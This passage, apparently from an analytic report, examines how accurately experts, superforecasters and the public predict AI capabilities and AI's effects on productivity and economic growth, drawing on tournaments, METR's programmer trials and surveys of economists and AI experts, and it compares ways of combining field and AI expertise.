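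Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own area were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the middle of the field and the bottom 3%.

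Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the rules "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that kept moving as before, which suits such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

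A median works because people's mistakes partly cancel. For example, the average forecast of Tetlock's hedgehogs beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs. A median can't help when most people are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI. The table gives the probability each group put on what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
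| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question, but both groups did badly. The experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

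Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

The experts therefore expected more progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may have known more about AI, or they may be more optimistic about technology, as the most knowledgeable people in Tichy's Delphi surveys were. If optimism explains the difference, whether experts look better than generalists depends on how well the technology happens to do in the years that someone checks.

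### Whether people underrate capability and overrate deployment

These results are weak evidence that forecasters underestimate what a technology will be able to do and overestimate how fast people will adopt it, because they come from very few questions. The four AI results are close to a single observation, since the same improvement in language models produced all of them. The climate questions involve a different technology, and one of them is about cost rather than adoption. The results don't show that anyone in the tournament underestimated a technology's capabilities and also overestimated how fast people would adopt it.

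Another set of forecasts about AI suggests the opposite. In late 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the predictions of the 421 participants. Most were junior and had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
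|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
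| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were roughly right about capability, apart from Cybench, but far too low on revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was too high on almost every test, and calls this pattern the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

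The forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey told them that the three companies were earning $4.7 billion a year, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, the fastest growth many of them had in mind, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue also doesn't measure impact, since a law firm can buy a subscription for every lawyer without billing fewer hours.

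Perhaps the errors depend on what has to happen before people can use a technology. Anyone with a bank card can subscribe to a chatbot. Removing carbon from the air requires someone to build a plant, and replacing a radiologist's reading requires regulators and insurers to change their rules. This would explain why forecasters underestimated AI revenue and overestimated carbon capture, but it is a guess made after seeing the results.

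### A slowdown that nobody forecast

The closest thing to a fair test for AI's effect on a field comes from software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, with 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large, public software projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with models that were among the best of early 2025.

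Before each task, the programmers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers also gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them for forecasts, offering most of them up to $50, and some up to $100, for accuracy. The table converts the answers into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
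|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| AI experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI slowed the programmers down, but at the end of the trial they believed it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with plausible values from 2% to 39%, but every forecast falls well outside that range.

The programmers, who were the experts in the field, were the least wrong. If the economists had known what the programmers knew, their forecast would have moved from 61 to 76 minutes, removing only about a quarter of the error. Misjudging AI, at least in the way that lost Litt his bet, is an unlikely explanation for the rest, because the tools already existed and many of the forecasters could have tried them. A wish for attention can't explain it either, since the forecasters stood to earn money by being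 right.

The programmers knew their work well enough that the times they predicted for tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times (1 would be a perfect match), but they couldn't judge how much difference AI made. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects so well that it had little to add, and worked on old projects averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable and lacked knowledge that the programmers had never written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

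The programmers could plainly see most of those reasons every working day, yet they still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Working with AI probably felt faster. Some said it took less effort, and a person who is less tired at the end of a task may well think it was shorter. This is a problem for any method that asks people in a field how much AI helps them, including the survey in which scientists said it saves them nearly seven hours a week.

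The trial covered 16 people in an unusual setting, and the researchers warned that AI might well help programmers on small or unfamiliar projects, or once the models improved.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates could be due to chance, since the plausible ranges run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

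METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

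The follow-up suggests that the slowdown was temporary. The 24% saving that the returning programmers had forecast for early 2025 is within the plausible range for their work in late 2025. Their forecast was wrong about the early-2025 tools, but it would have been a better guide to the following year than the measured slowdown. Programmers may also have become better judges of AI. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

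People still report much larger gains from AI than anyone has measured. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown. The survey and the trial had different participants, and value isn't the same as speed, but METR itself doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

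Some of the speed-up must be real by now. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models made those time estimates, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical programmers. More code per person also doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more finished software, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found with software releases.

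### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have scored field experts, AI experts and generalists on the same resolved questions about AI's impact on a field. METR's trial had field experts and AI experts but no superforecasters, and its forecasters answered in effect one question, so a single surprise decided the ranking. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had superforecasters and dozens of resolved questions, but its AI questions were about AI progress, not AI's effect on a profession. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026), looked at about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. It found that the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often things happened, but a crowd's score doesn't show how its specialists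 did compared with its generalists.

In a fair test, radiologists, AI researchers and superforecasters, for example, would predict what share of American mammograms AI will read first in 2028 and how many radiologists will then be in practice. The groups would have to be the same size, because larger groups gain more from averaging, and the questions would have to cover several fields so that one surprise couldn't decide the result. Questions about capability would also have to be separate from those about adoption and demand. Otherwise a group could get the number of radiologists right by making two mistakes that cancel out, as Remus and Levy may have done with lawyers. LEAP comes closest to this design, but few of its experts work in the fields they are forecasting, and it doesn't seem to have published any accuracy scores yet.

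## Disagreement today about AI and about its effects

Before anyone knows whose forecasts are right, researchers can study what field experts and AI experts disagree about. If they disagree mainly about how good AI will get, knowing the field won't settle much of the dispute. If they expect similar AI capabilities but different effects, the dispute is about adoption, demand and institutions, which are all part of knowing the field.

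### The argument that people disagree about AI

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points, and the highest is about 30, from a model by Epoch AI. AI insiders tend towards the high end. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Amodei's figure of 10–15% a year and an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that puts possible growth at 30% or more.

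Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham thinks the two sides differ much less about how fast firms adopt AI or how well its output can replace human output.

The assumptions he lists beside each forecast support him. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks, saving 27% of the labour cost on each. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI can do every task within 20 years, and get growth of 18% a year and a fall in wages of about 85%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also traces the range of forecasts to three questions, starting with which jobs AI can automate.

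But some of the disagreement is about economics. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe Epoch AI's model as an attempt to bridge the gap between economists and AI practitioners. In that model, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Acemoglu's gain rises in proportion to the share of tasks, so at 30% his method would add about 0.5 points a year, or 1.7 if AI saved the whole labour cost of those tasks. His method is meant for small changes, so the comparison is crude, but even the higher figure is about 18 points below Epoch's for the same share of tasks.

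One reason is that Epoch AI's model assumes society will invest whatever amount is best in the long run, which in the model was about $25 trillion for 2025. This is an assumption about investors rather than AI. The model's lead author doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

Published forecasts can't tell us whether Acemoglu and Korinek would agree about the same AI, because each forecaster imagined a different one. To find out, someone has to ask people like them to forecast the effects of the same AI.

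### Asking everyone about the same AI

Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
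- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, it outdoes every freelance programmer and paralegal, and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can clean up and fix the plumbing in any home.

Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would best match reality, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. For some questions, including growth, they also gave low and high estimates to show how unsure each person was.

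### How the variance decomposition works

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. To get one variance for a whole group, Karger and colleagues in effect pick a forecaster at random, then a scenario using that person's probabilities, then a growth rate from that person's range for the scenario. Repeating this many times would give a set of growth rates. The decomposition shows how much of the variance in these rates comes from forecasters' own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between them.

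Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. The researchers combine the slow and moderate scenarios because they asked for low and high estimates only overall and under the rapid scenario.

| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

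The "give or take" figures are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the average growth in each scenario. It is 7.6% if progress is rapid, where A counts four times as much as B because A thinks this scenario four times as likely. Otherwise it is 2.24%. The average probability of rapid progress is 25%.
2. Separate the variance between scenarios from the variance within them. The part between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39. The part within them is 0.66, so the total is 6.05.
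3. Split the part within scenarios. The forecasters' own uncertainty about growth contributes 0.47. The other 0.19 comes from A and B expecting different growth in the same scenario.
4. Split the part between scenarios. A and B are each 15 points away from the average probability of 25%, so their disagreement contributes (0.15 × 5.36)² = 0.65. The remaining 4.74 is their own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

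A and B therefore disagree more than three times as much about AI (0.65) as about its effects (0.19), so Cunningham would be right about these two.

### What the economists disagree about

The table compares the invented pair with the real economists. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Share of the variance | Invented pair | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, labour force participation in 2050 |
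|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within scenarios | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will come | 78.4% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will come | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

About 84% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 comes from their own uncertainty. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about which level will come accounts for 0.3%. For 2050, the economists disagree much more about how many people will work, but still hardly at all because of their views on AI's progress.

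The economists disagree about AI, even though the figure is only 0.3%. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The figure is small mainly because they don't expect rapid progress to change growth much. Step 4 multiplies the spread in probabilities by the difference in growth between the scenarios. That difference is 5.4 points for the invented pair, but the published shares imply only about one point for the economists. If they expected a difference of about seven points, and nothing else changed, their disagreement about AI would matter as much as their disagreement about its effects.

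The result therefore depends on the economists' shared belief that much better AI would raise growth only a little by 2030. Their written reasons were mostly about the economy. They wrote that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

A simpler comparison, without fitted distributions, gives a similar answer. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average probability forecast growth of 2.6% to 2030, and the others forecast 2.2%, though most of the forecasts in the two groups overlap. For the rapid scenario itself, the first group forecast slightly less growth than the second, 3.3% against 3.5%.

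### Comparing the groups

The next table gives each group's average probability of rapid progress and its forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. The last column gives the range that contains the middle half of the group's forecasts.

| Group | Probability of rapid progress | Median growth if rapid | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
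| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

AI experts and economists gave rapid progress almost the same probability, but the AI experts expected much more growth from it. Replacing one set of answers at a time, as with the surveyors, shows which difference matters. Weighting each group's median growth forecast for each scenario by the probability it gave that scenario yields 2.6% for the economists and 3.7% for the AI experts. Giving the economists the AI experts' probabilities closes only 0.02 points of that gap, while giving them the AI experts' growth forecasts closes nearly all of it. The calculation exaggerates the gap, since the groups' own overall forecasts were 2.5% and 3.0%, but it clearly suggests that they disagree about the effects of AI and not about AI itself.

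Disagreement within groups is generally larger than disagreement between them. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 3.1% or less, below the economists' median, while another quarter expected 10% or more. The economists are an exception on this question, because the middle half of their forecasts span only 1.5 points, less than the 1.8 points by which their median falls below the AI experts'. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 62% of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, so they also disagree about how AI will affect work.

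Knowing only that someone is an AI expert doesn't reveal much about their forecast. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which AI experts misjudge the economy and economists misjudge AI.

### Whether the survey separates AI from its effects

The method counts a disagreement as economic whenever two people make different forecasts under the same scenario. This is correct only if both people imagined the same AI, and there are several reasons to think they didn't.

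Each scenario combines research, programming, creative work, office work and robotics, so two people who both accept the rapid scenario may imagine different mixtures. Karger and colleagues admit this but think the effect was small, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

The scenarios also cap the price of AI at a professional's pay but don't otherwise specify it. An AI that costs as much as a paralegal would change a law firm much less than one that costs a thousandth as much, and respondents could assume either. Amodei's "powerful AI" runs as millions of copies at many times human speed, while the rapid scenario doesn't specify the number of copies. A person who expects 15% growth may therefore have a stronger AI in mind than the one in the survey, which would partly support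 Cunningham.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about AI, because someone who thinks slow progress is likely will expect less growth from the combined scenario. But the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation this hidden disagreement accounts for about one of the 16.1 percentage points.

The dates are a bigger problem. The descriptions are of AI at the end of 2030, but the forecasts of growth to 2030 run from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030. AI that arrives late in 2030 can't raise growth in 2027, so the scenarios could hardly have made much difference to those forecasts. The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite problem, because the descriptions stop twenty years earlier. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about AI in 2045, and the method counts that as disagreement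 about economics. Some of the 39.7% for labour force participation is probably disagreement about AI after 2030.

Information shown in the survey may also have made respondents' answers more alike. The growth question included a graph of past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have stayed too close to it, which would hide disagreement about AI's effects. The probability question included the averages from an earlier panel of experts, who gave 30% to slow progress, 48% to moderate and 22% to rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47%. If they stayed close to the panel's figures, the survey also hid disagreement about how fast AI will progress. They didn't simply copy those figures, though, since they gave rapid progress only 14%.

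Finally, the survey may have missed the people Cunningham had in mind. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, and 27 people in the final sample worked in the AI industry. Someone who expects the economy to double within a few years may not want to spend eight hours forecasting growth in 2050. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may lack the most extreme views.

A second sample gives their conclusion some support. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth to 2030. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists expected about half a point more growth than those in the main survey. This gap appeared in all three scenarios, so their higher probability of rapid progress explains little of it. However, the two samples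 were made up of different people, and the panel's growth forecast to 2030 has the same problem with dates.

The survey is good evidence that economists disagree more about AI's effects than about its progress, at least up to 2030 and for the AI described in its scenarios. It doesn't refute Cunningham's claim about economists and the most optimistic insiders, because few such insiders took part and the scenarios may not describe the AI they expect.

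### Agreement and error

A variance decomposition measures how much forecasters differ from each other, regardless of what actually happens. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the variance among their forecasts. If four people forecast growth of 2.4%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 2.6%, and growth turns out to be 5%, almost all of their error is shared, so a study of their disagreements would miss it.

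Before METR's first trial with programmers, economists and AI experts gave almost the same forecast of how much time AI would save, but AI slowed the programmers down.

The median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year to 2030, and the superforecasters and AI experts gave the same figure. The forecasts may agree because they are right, or because everyone started from the same history. Published forecasts also share inputs. Acemoglu took his 23% of exposed tasks from one study, and Cunningham's notes show that forecasts by researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model use the same number. If that number is too low, all three forecasts are too low, and their similarity is no evidence that they are right.

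People who give different forecasts can't all be right, so the economists' disagreement about AI's effects shows that some of them misjudge how the economy responds, though not which ones. It doesn't show whether all of them misjudge AI. The 0.3% means only that the economists' differences about AI hardly affect their growth forecasts, not that forecasts of AI are reliable.

Karger and colleagues hope that the forecasts will eventually show whose predictions to trust. They also asked about shorter-term outcomes, including unemployment in March 2026 and the revenue of the largest AI company at the end of that year, so they can score some answers long before 2030. But people who are good at forecasting unemployment a few months ahead may not be good at forecasting how AI will affect work.

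### From the whole economy to a single field

The survey had no radiologists forecasting radiology or lawyers forecasting law. But its economists disagreed mostly about how quickly firms adopt technology, whether new jobs replace lost ones and how governments respond. The same kinds of question caused trouble for forecasts about radiology and law, which suggests that forecasters' knowledge of the field is worth studying.

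The shares for the whole economy don't carry over to a single field. Errors about separate fields partly cancel out across an economy, so unexpectedly slow adoption in hospitals may offset unexpectedly fast adoption in software. In a single field, one regulator's decision can change the outcome, which leaves more room for disagreement about the field. But AI can affect one field much more than it affects total growth, which makes disagreement about AI more important there.

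The formula for human hours shows when this happens. Suppose two forecasters expect AI to be able to do 20% and 80% of the relevant work, and both expect flat demand. In a field like radiology, this work makes up 36% of hours and about half of workplaces use the AI, so they forecast that the field will need 97 and 86 hours for every 100 it needs now, a difference of about 10 hours. If the work fills 90% of hours and every workplace uses the AI, they forecast 82 and 28, a difference of 54. How much a disagreement about AI matters therefore depends on facts about the field.

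The survey came closest to asking about single fields when it asked about occupations. Each economist saw 10 of 43 occupational groups and ranked them by how much employment would grow or shrink by 2030. Most expected growth for care workers and health professionals, and decline for clerks and machine operators. The rankings were almost the same when economists assumed rapid AI progress, and the differences could have been due to chance. The economists' forecasts had no visible relation to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores for the same occupations.

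Some of the economists may have thought that employers would adopt AI too slowly to matter by 2030, and some may have relied on past trends in each occupation. The sample is too small to tell. Either way, the economists didn't treat exposure to AI as a guide to which jobs would shrink.

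## Ways to combine knowledge of a field with knowledge of AI

Few people know both a field and AI as well as Mongan does, so a forecaster usually has to get the two kinds of knowledge from different people. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests one way to combine them. AI experts could estimate how likely each scenario is, and field experts could predict what would happen in it.

### Splitting the question

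A forecaster can combine the answers by multiplying the forecast for each scenario by its probability and adding the results. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.0% a year to 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. The economists' own average probabilities for these scenarios were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, so the combined forecast is 0.77 + 1.23 + 0.46, or about 2.5%.

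The table uses the same economists' forecasts throughout, with probabilities from different sources. The last column does this for another survey question, the share of working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median economist's answers for the three scenarios were 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2%, up from about 3% in 2024.

| Source of the probabilities | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth to 2030 | Hours assisted by AI |
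|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.47% | 12.6% |
| AI experts in the same survey | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 2.48% | 12.9% |
| AI experts on the LEAP panel, February 2026 | 20% | 55% | 23% | 2.64% | 14.6% |
| An invented group of optimists | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.76% | 16.4% |

(The LEAP figures are medians and add up to 98%, so the calculation scales them up slightly.)

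Using the AI experts' actual probabilities barely changes the growth forecast. Even the invented optimists raise it by only 0.3 points, and no probabilities could raise it above 3.3%, the growth the economists expect if progress is rapid. The AI experts matter more for the second question, where the optimists raise the forecast by almost a third. Before recruiting AI experts, a forecaster should ask the field experts how much their answers differ between scenarios, because better probabilities won't help much if the answers hardly differ.

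One check on the method is to combine a single group's own answers and compare the result with the overall forecast that the group gave directly. For growth, the economists' answers combine to 2.5%, which matches their direct forecast. The AI experts' answers combine to 2.8%, but their median direct forecast was 2.5%. For working hours, the economists' answers combine to 12.6%, but their direct forecast was 10.1%. Some of the mismatch arises because the arithmetic is exact for averages but not for medians. A few very high forecasts raise a group's average but not its median. Some respondents may also have answered inconsistently.

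A combined figure also hides how unsure the field experts are. For rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1.2% and a 10% chance that it would be above 5.5%. Someone planning for that scenario needs this range more than the combined figure of 2.5%.

A forecast for a single field is more accurate if it multiplies AI's ability by its adoption rate in each scenario before averaging across scenarios. Suppose AI experts give a 20% chance that AI will be able to do 20% of surveyors' report-writing, a 40% chance that it will be able to do 50%, and a 40% chance that it will be able to do 80%. Suppose also that surveyors say reports take up half their hours, and expect 30%, 60% and 90% of offices to use the AI in the three cases. If demand stays the same, the profession would need 97, 85 or 64 hours for every 100 it needs now, or 79 on average. Averaging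 ability and adoption separately before multiplying gives 82, which underestimates the saving because it ignores that more offices adopt the AI when it is more capable.

Writing the scenarios also takes a field expert. Karger and colleagues described AI partly by the freelance programming jobs it could do, from which a radiologist can learn very little. A useful scenario for radiology would specify how many of the things a radiologist looks for the AI can find, and whether it still finds them at a hospital its developers have never seen. Someone who thinks of radiology as simple image classification can't write that scenario, so the field experts have to start work before the AI experts do.

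*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions for another reason. Governments have made little use of forecasts, partly because most don't show what difference a government's own decisions would make. Karger and colleagues did ask about such decisions. For example, the median economist expected retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point in 2030. A medical school might ask how many radiologists the country will need if Medicare starts paying for scans that only an AI has read, and how many if it doesn't.

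Nobody seems to have tested whether combining forecasts from experts in a field and experts in AI is more accurate than relying on either group alone. Such a test would need many questions, because most conditional forecasts are never scored.

### Briefing the technology experts

Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan (2021) proposed a different arrangement in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Technical experts still forecast a technology's cost and performance, but people who understand adoption and public policy also contribute judgments, and the two groups exchange views repeatedly. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that might shape a technology's future gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

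Wider ranges are an improvement if the old ones were too narrow, which they usually are. But a forecaster can widen every range without learning anything, and the pilot didn't show that the briefed forecasters were more accurate. A briefing might make people more cautious just by reminding them that a lot can go wrong. The way researchers run a survey can also affect how confident people sound. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* examined this in 16 surveys of 169 experts about the cost of five energy technologies in 2030.

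A short briefing can do more for forecasters like Hinton than widen their range. It could have told him that reading scans takes about a third of many radiologists' time, which would have moved his central forecast. A briefing would have been less use to the economists and AI experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial with programmers. They had a detailed description of the trial and still expected AI to save nearly 40% of the programmers' time. Briefings are good for passing on facts that somebody already knows, and before the trial nobody knew how much the tools slowed programmers down.

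### Delphi panels

A forecaster can also put field experts and AI experts on the same panel instead of briefing one group. In a Delphi survey, the kind that Tichy analysed, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends them a summary of the group's forecasts and reasons between rounds, and usually takes the average or median of the last round as the group's forecast. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, says a good facilitator can make a big difference, since the experts rely on that person to pass on anything important the others know.

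Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups did better than "statistical" groups, whose members' separate answers the researchers combined, in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. The evidence that Delphi beats discussion is much weaker, because if it had no advantage, it would still do better in at least five of six untied comparisons about 11% of the time, but in at least 12 of 14 less than 1% of the time. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

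It is harder to say whether Delphi helps to combine two kinds of expertise. Rowe and Wright complain that the experiments did not control how much the panellists knew relative to one another, or what kind of feedback they got. Someone mixing radiologists with AI researchers would most want to know about those two things. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that few validation studies existed and that many left out the relevant conditions. Doos and colleagues accept that several rounds can improve a forecast, but note that commentators advise against relying on expert opinion alone, as eight of the 15 health forecasting exercises they reviewed did.

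A panel of AI researchers and experts in a field could easily lose the experts' knowledge. Suppose nine AI researchers think that hospitals will soon need 50 hours of radiologists' time for every 100 they need now, and one radiologist says 110. The median is 50. If the facilitator reports only the median, the radiologist may give way to the majority. If the facilitator also passes on the radiologist's reason, that most of the job isn't reading scans, the other nine can correct their forecasts. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating the panel, but it also hides which answer came from the radiologist.

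The person who combines the answers therefore has a lot of influence. *Expert opinion in decision-making* (2026) reviewed 23 studies that used experts to help assess medical treatments and found six ways of consulting them. In a face-to-face consensus panel, the experts combine their views themselves, while in a Delphi survey the researcher combines them. A researcher who knows only the field or only AI may not recognise which of the experts' reasons matter.

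### Making people argue it out

The Forecasting Research Institute went much further in April and May 2023. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, on the risk that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who weren't. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group, who were all experts in the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts.

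Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of this change had nothing to do with the arguments, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

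Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. In one example from the Institute, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts must average 25%, because otherwise the person would already have a reason to change the original forecast. In a good crux, the two forecasts are far apart and the answer would move the two sides towards each other.

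One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weaker cruxes. Both groups would have learned a lot from knowing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030, probably because they trusted those peers to react to new evidence.

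The project found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also largely agreed about AI's long-run ability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

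This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get one good forecast by bringing two kinds of expert together. But human extinction is about the hardest subject for this, because neither side can look up the answer or wait for it. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly. A dispute about radiologists has better cruxes, such as whether Medicare will pay for a scan that no doctor has read, and is partly about facts, such as how radiologists spend the day. An adversarial collaboration on a single profession might therefore get further, but it would need participants who know the profession. The 2023 project paired experts on AI risk with generalists rather than field experts.

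### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

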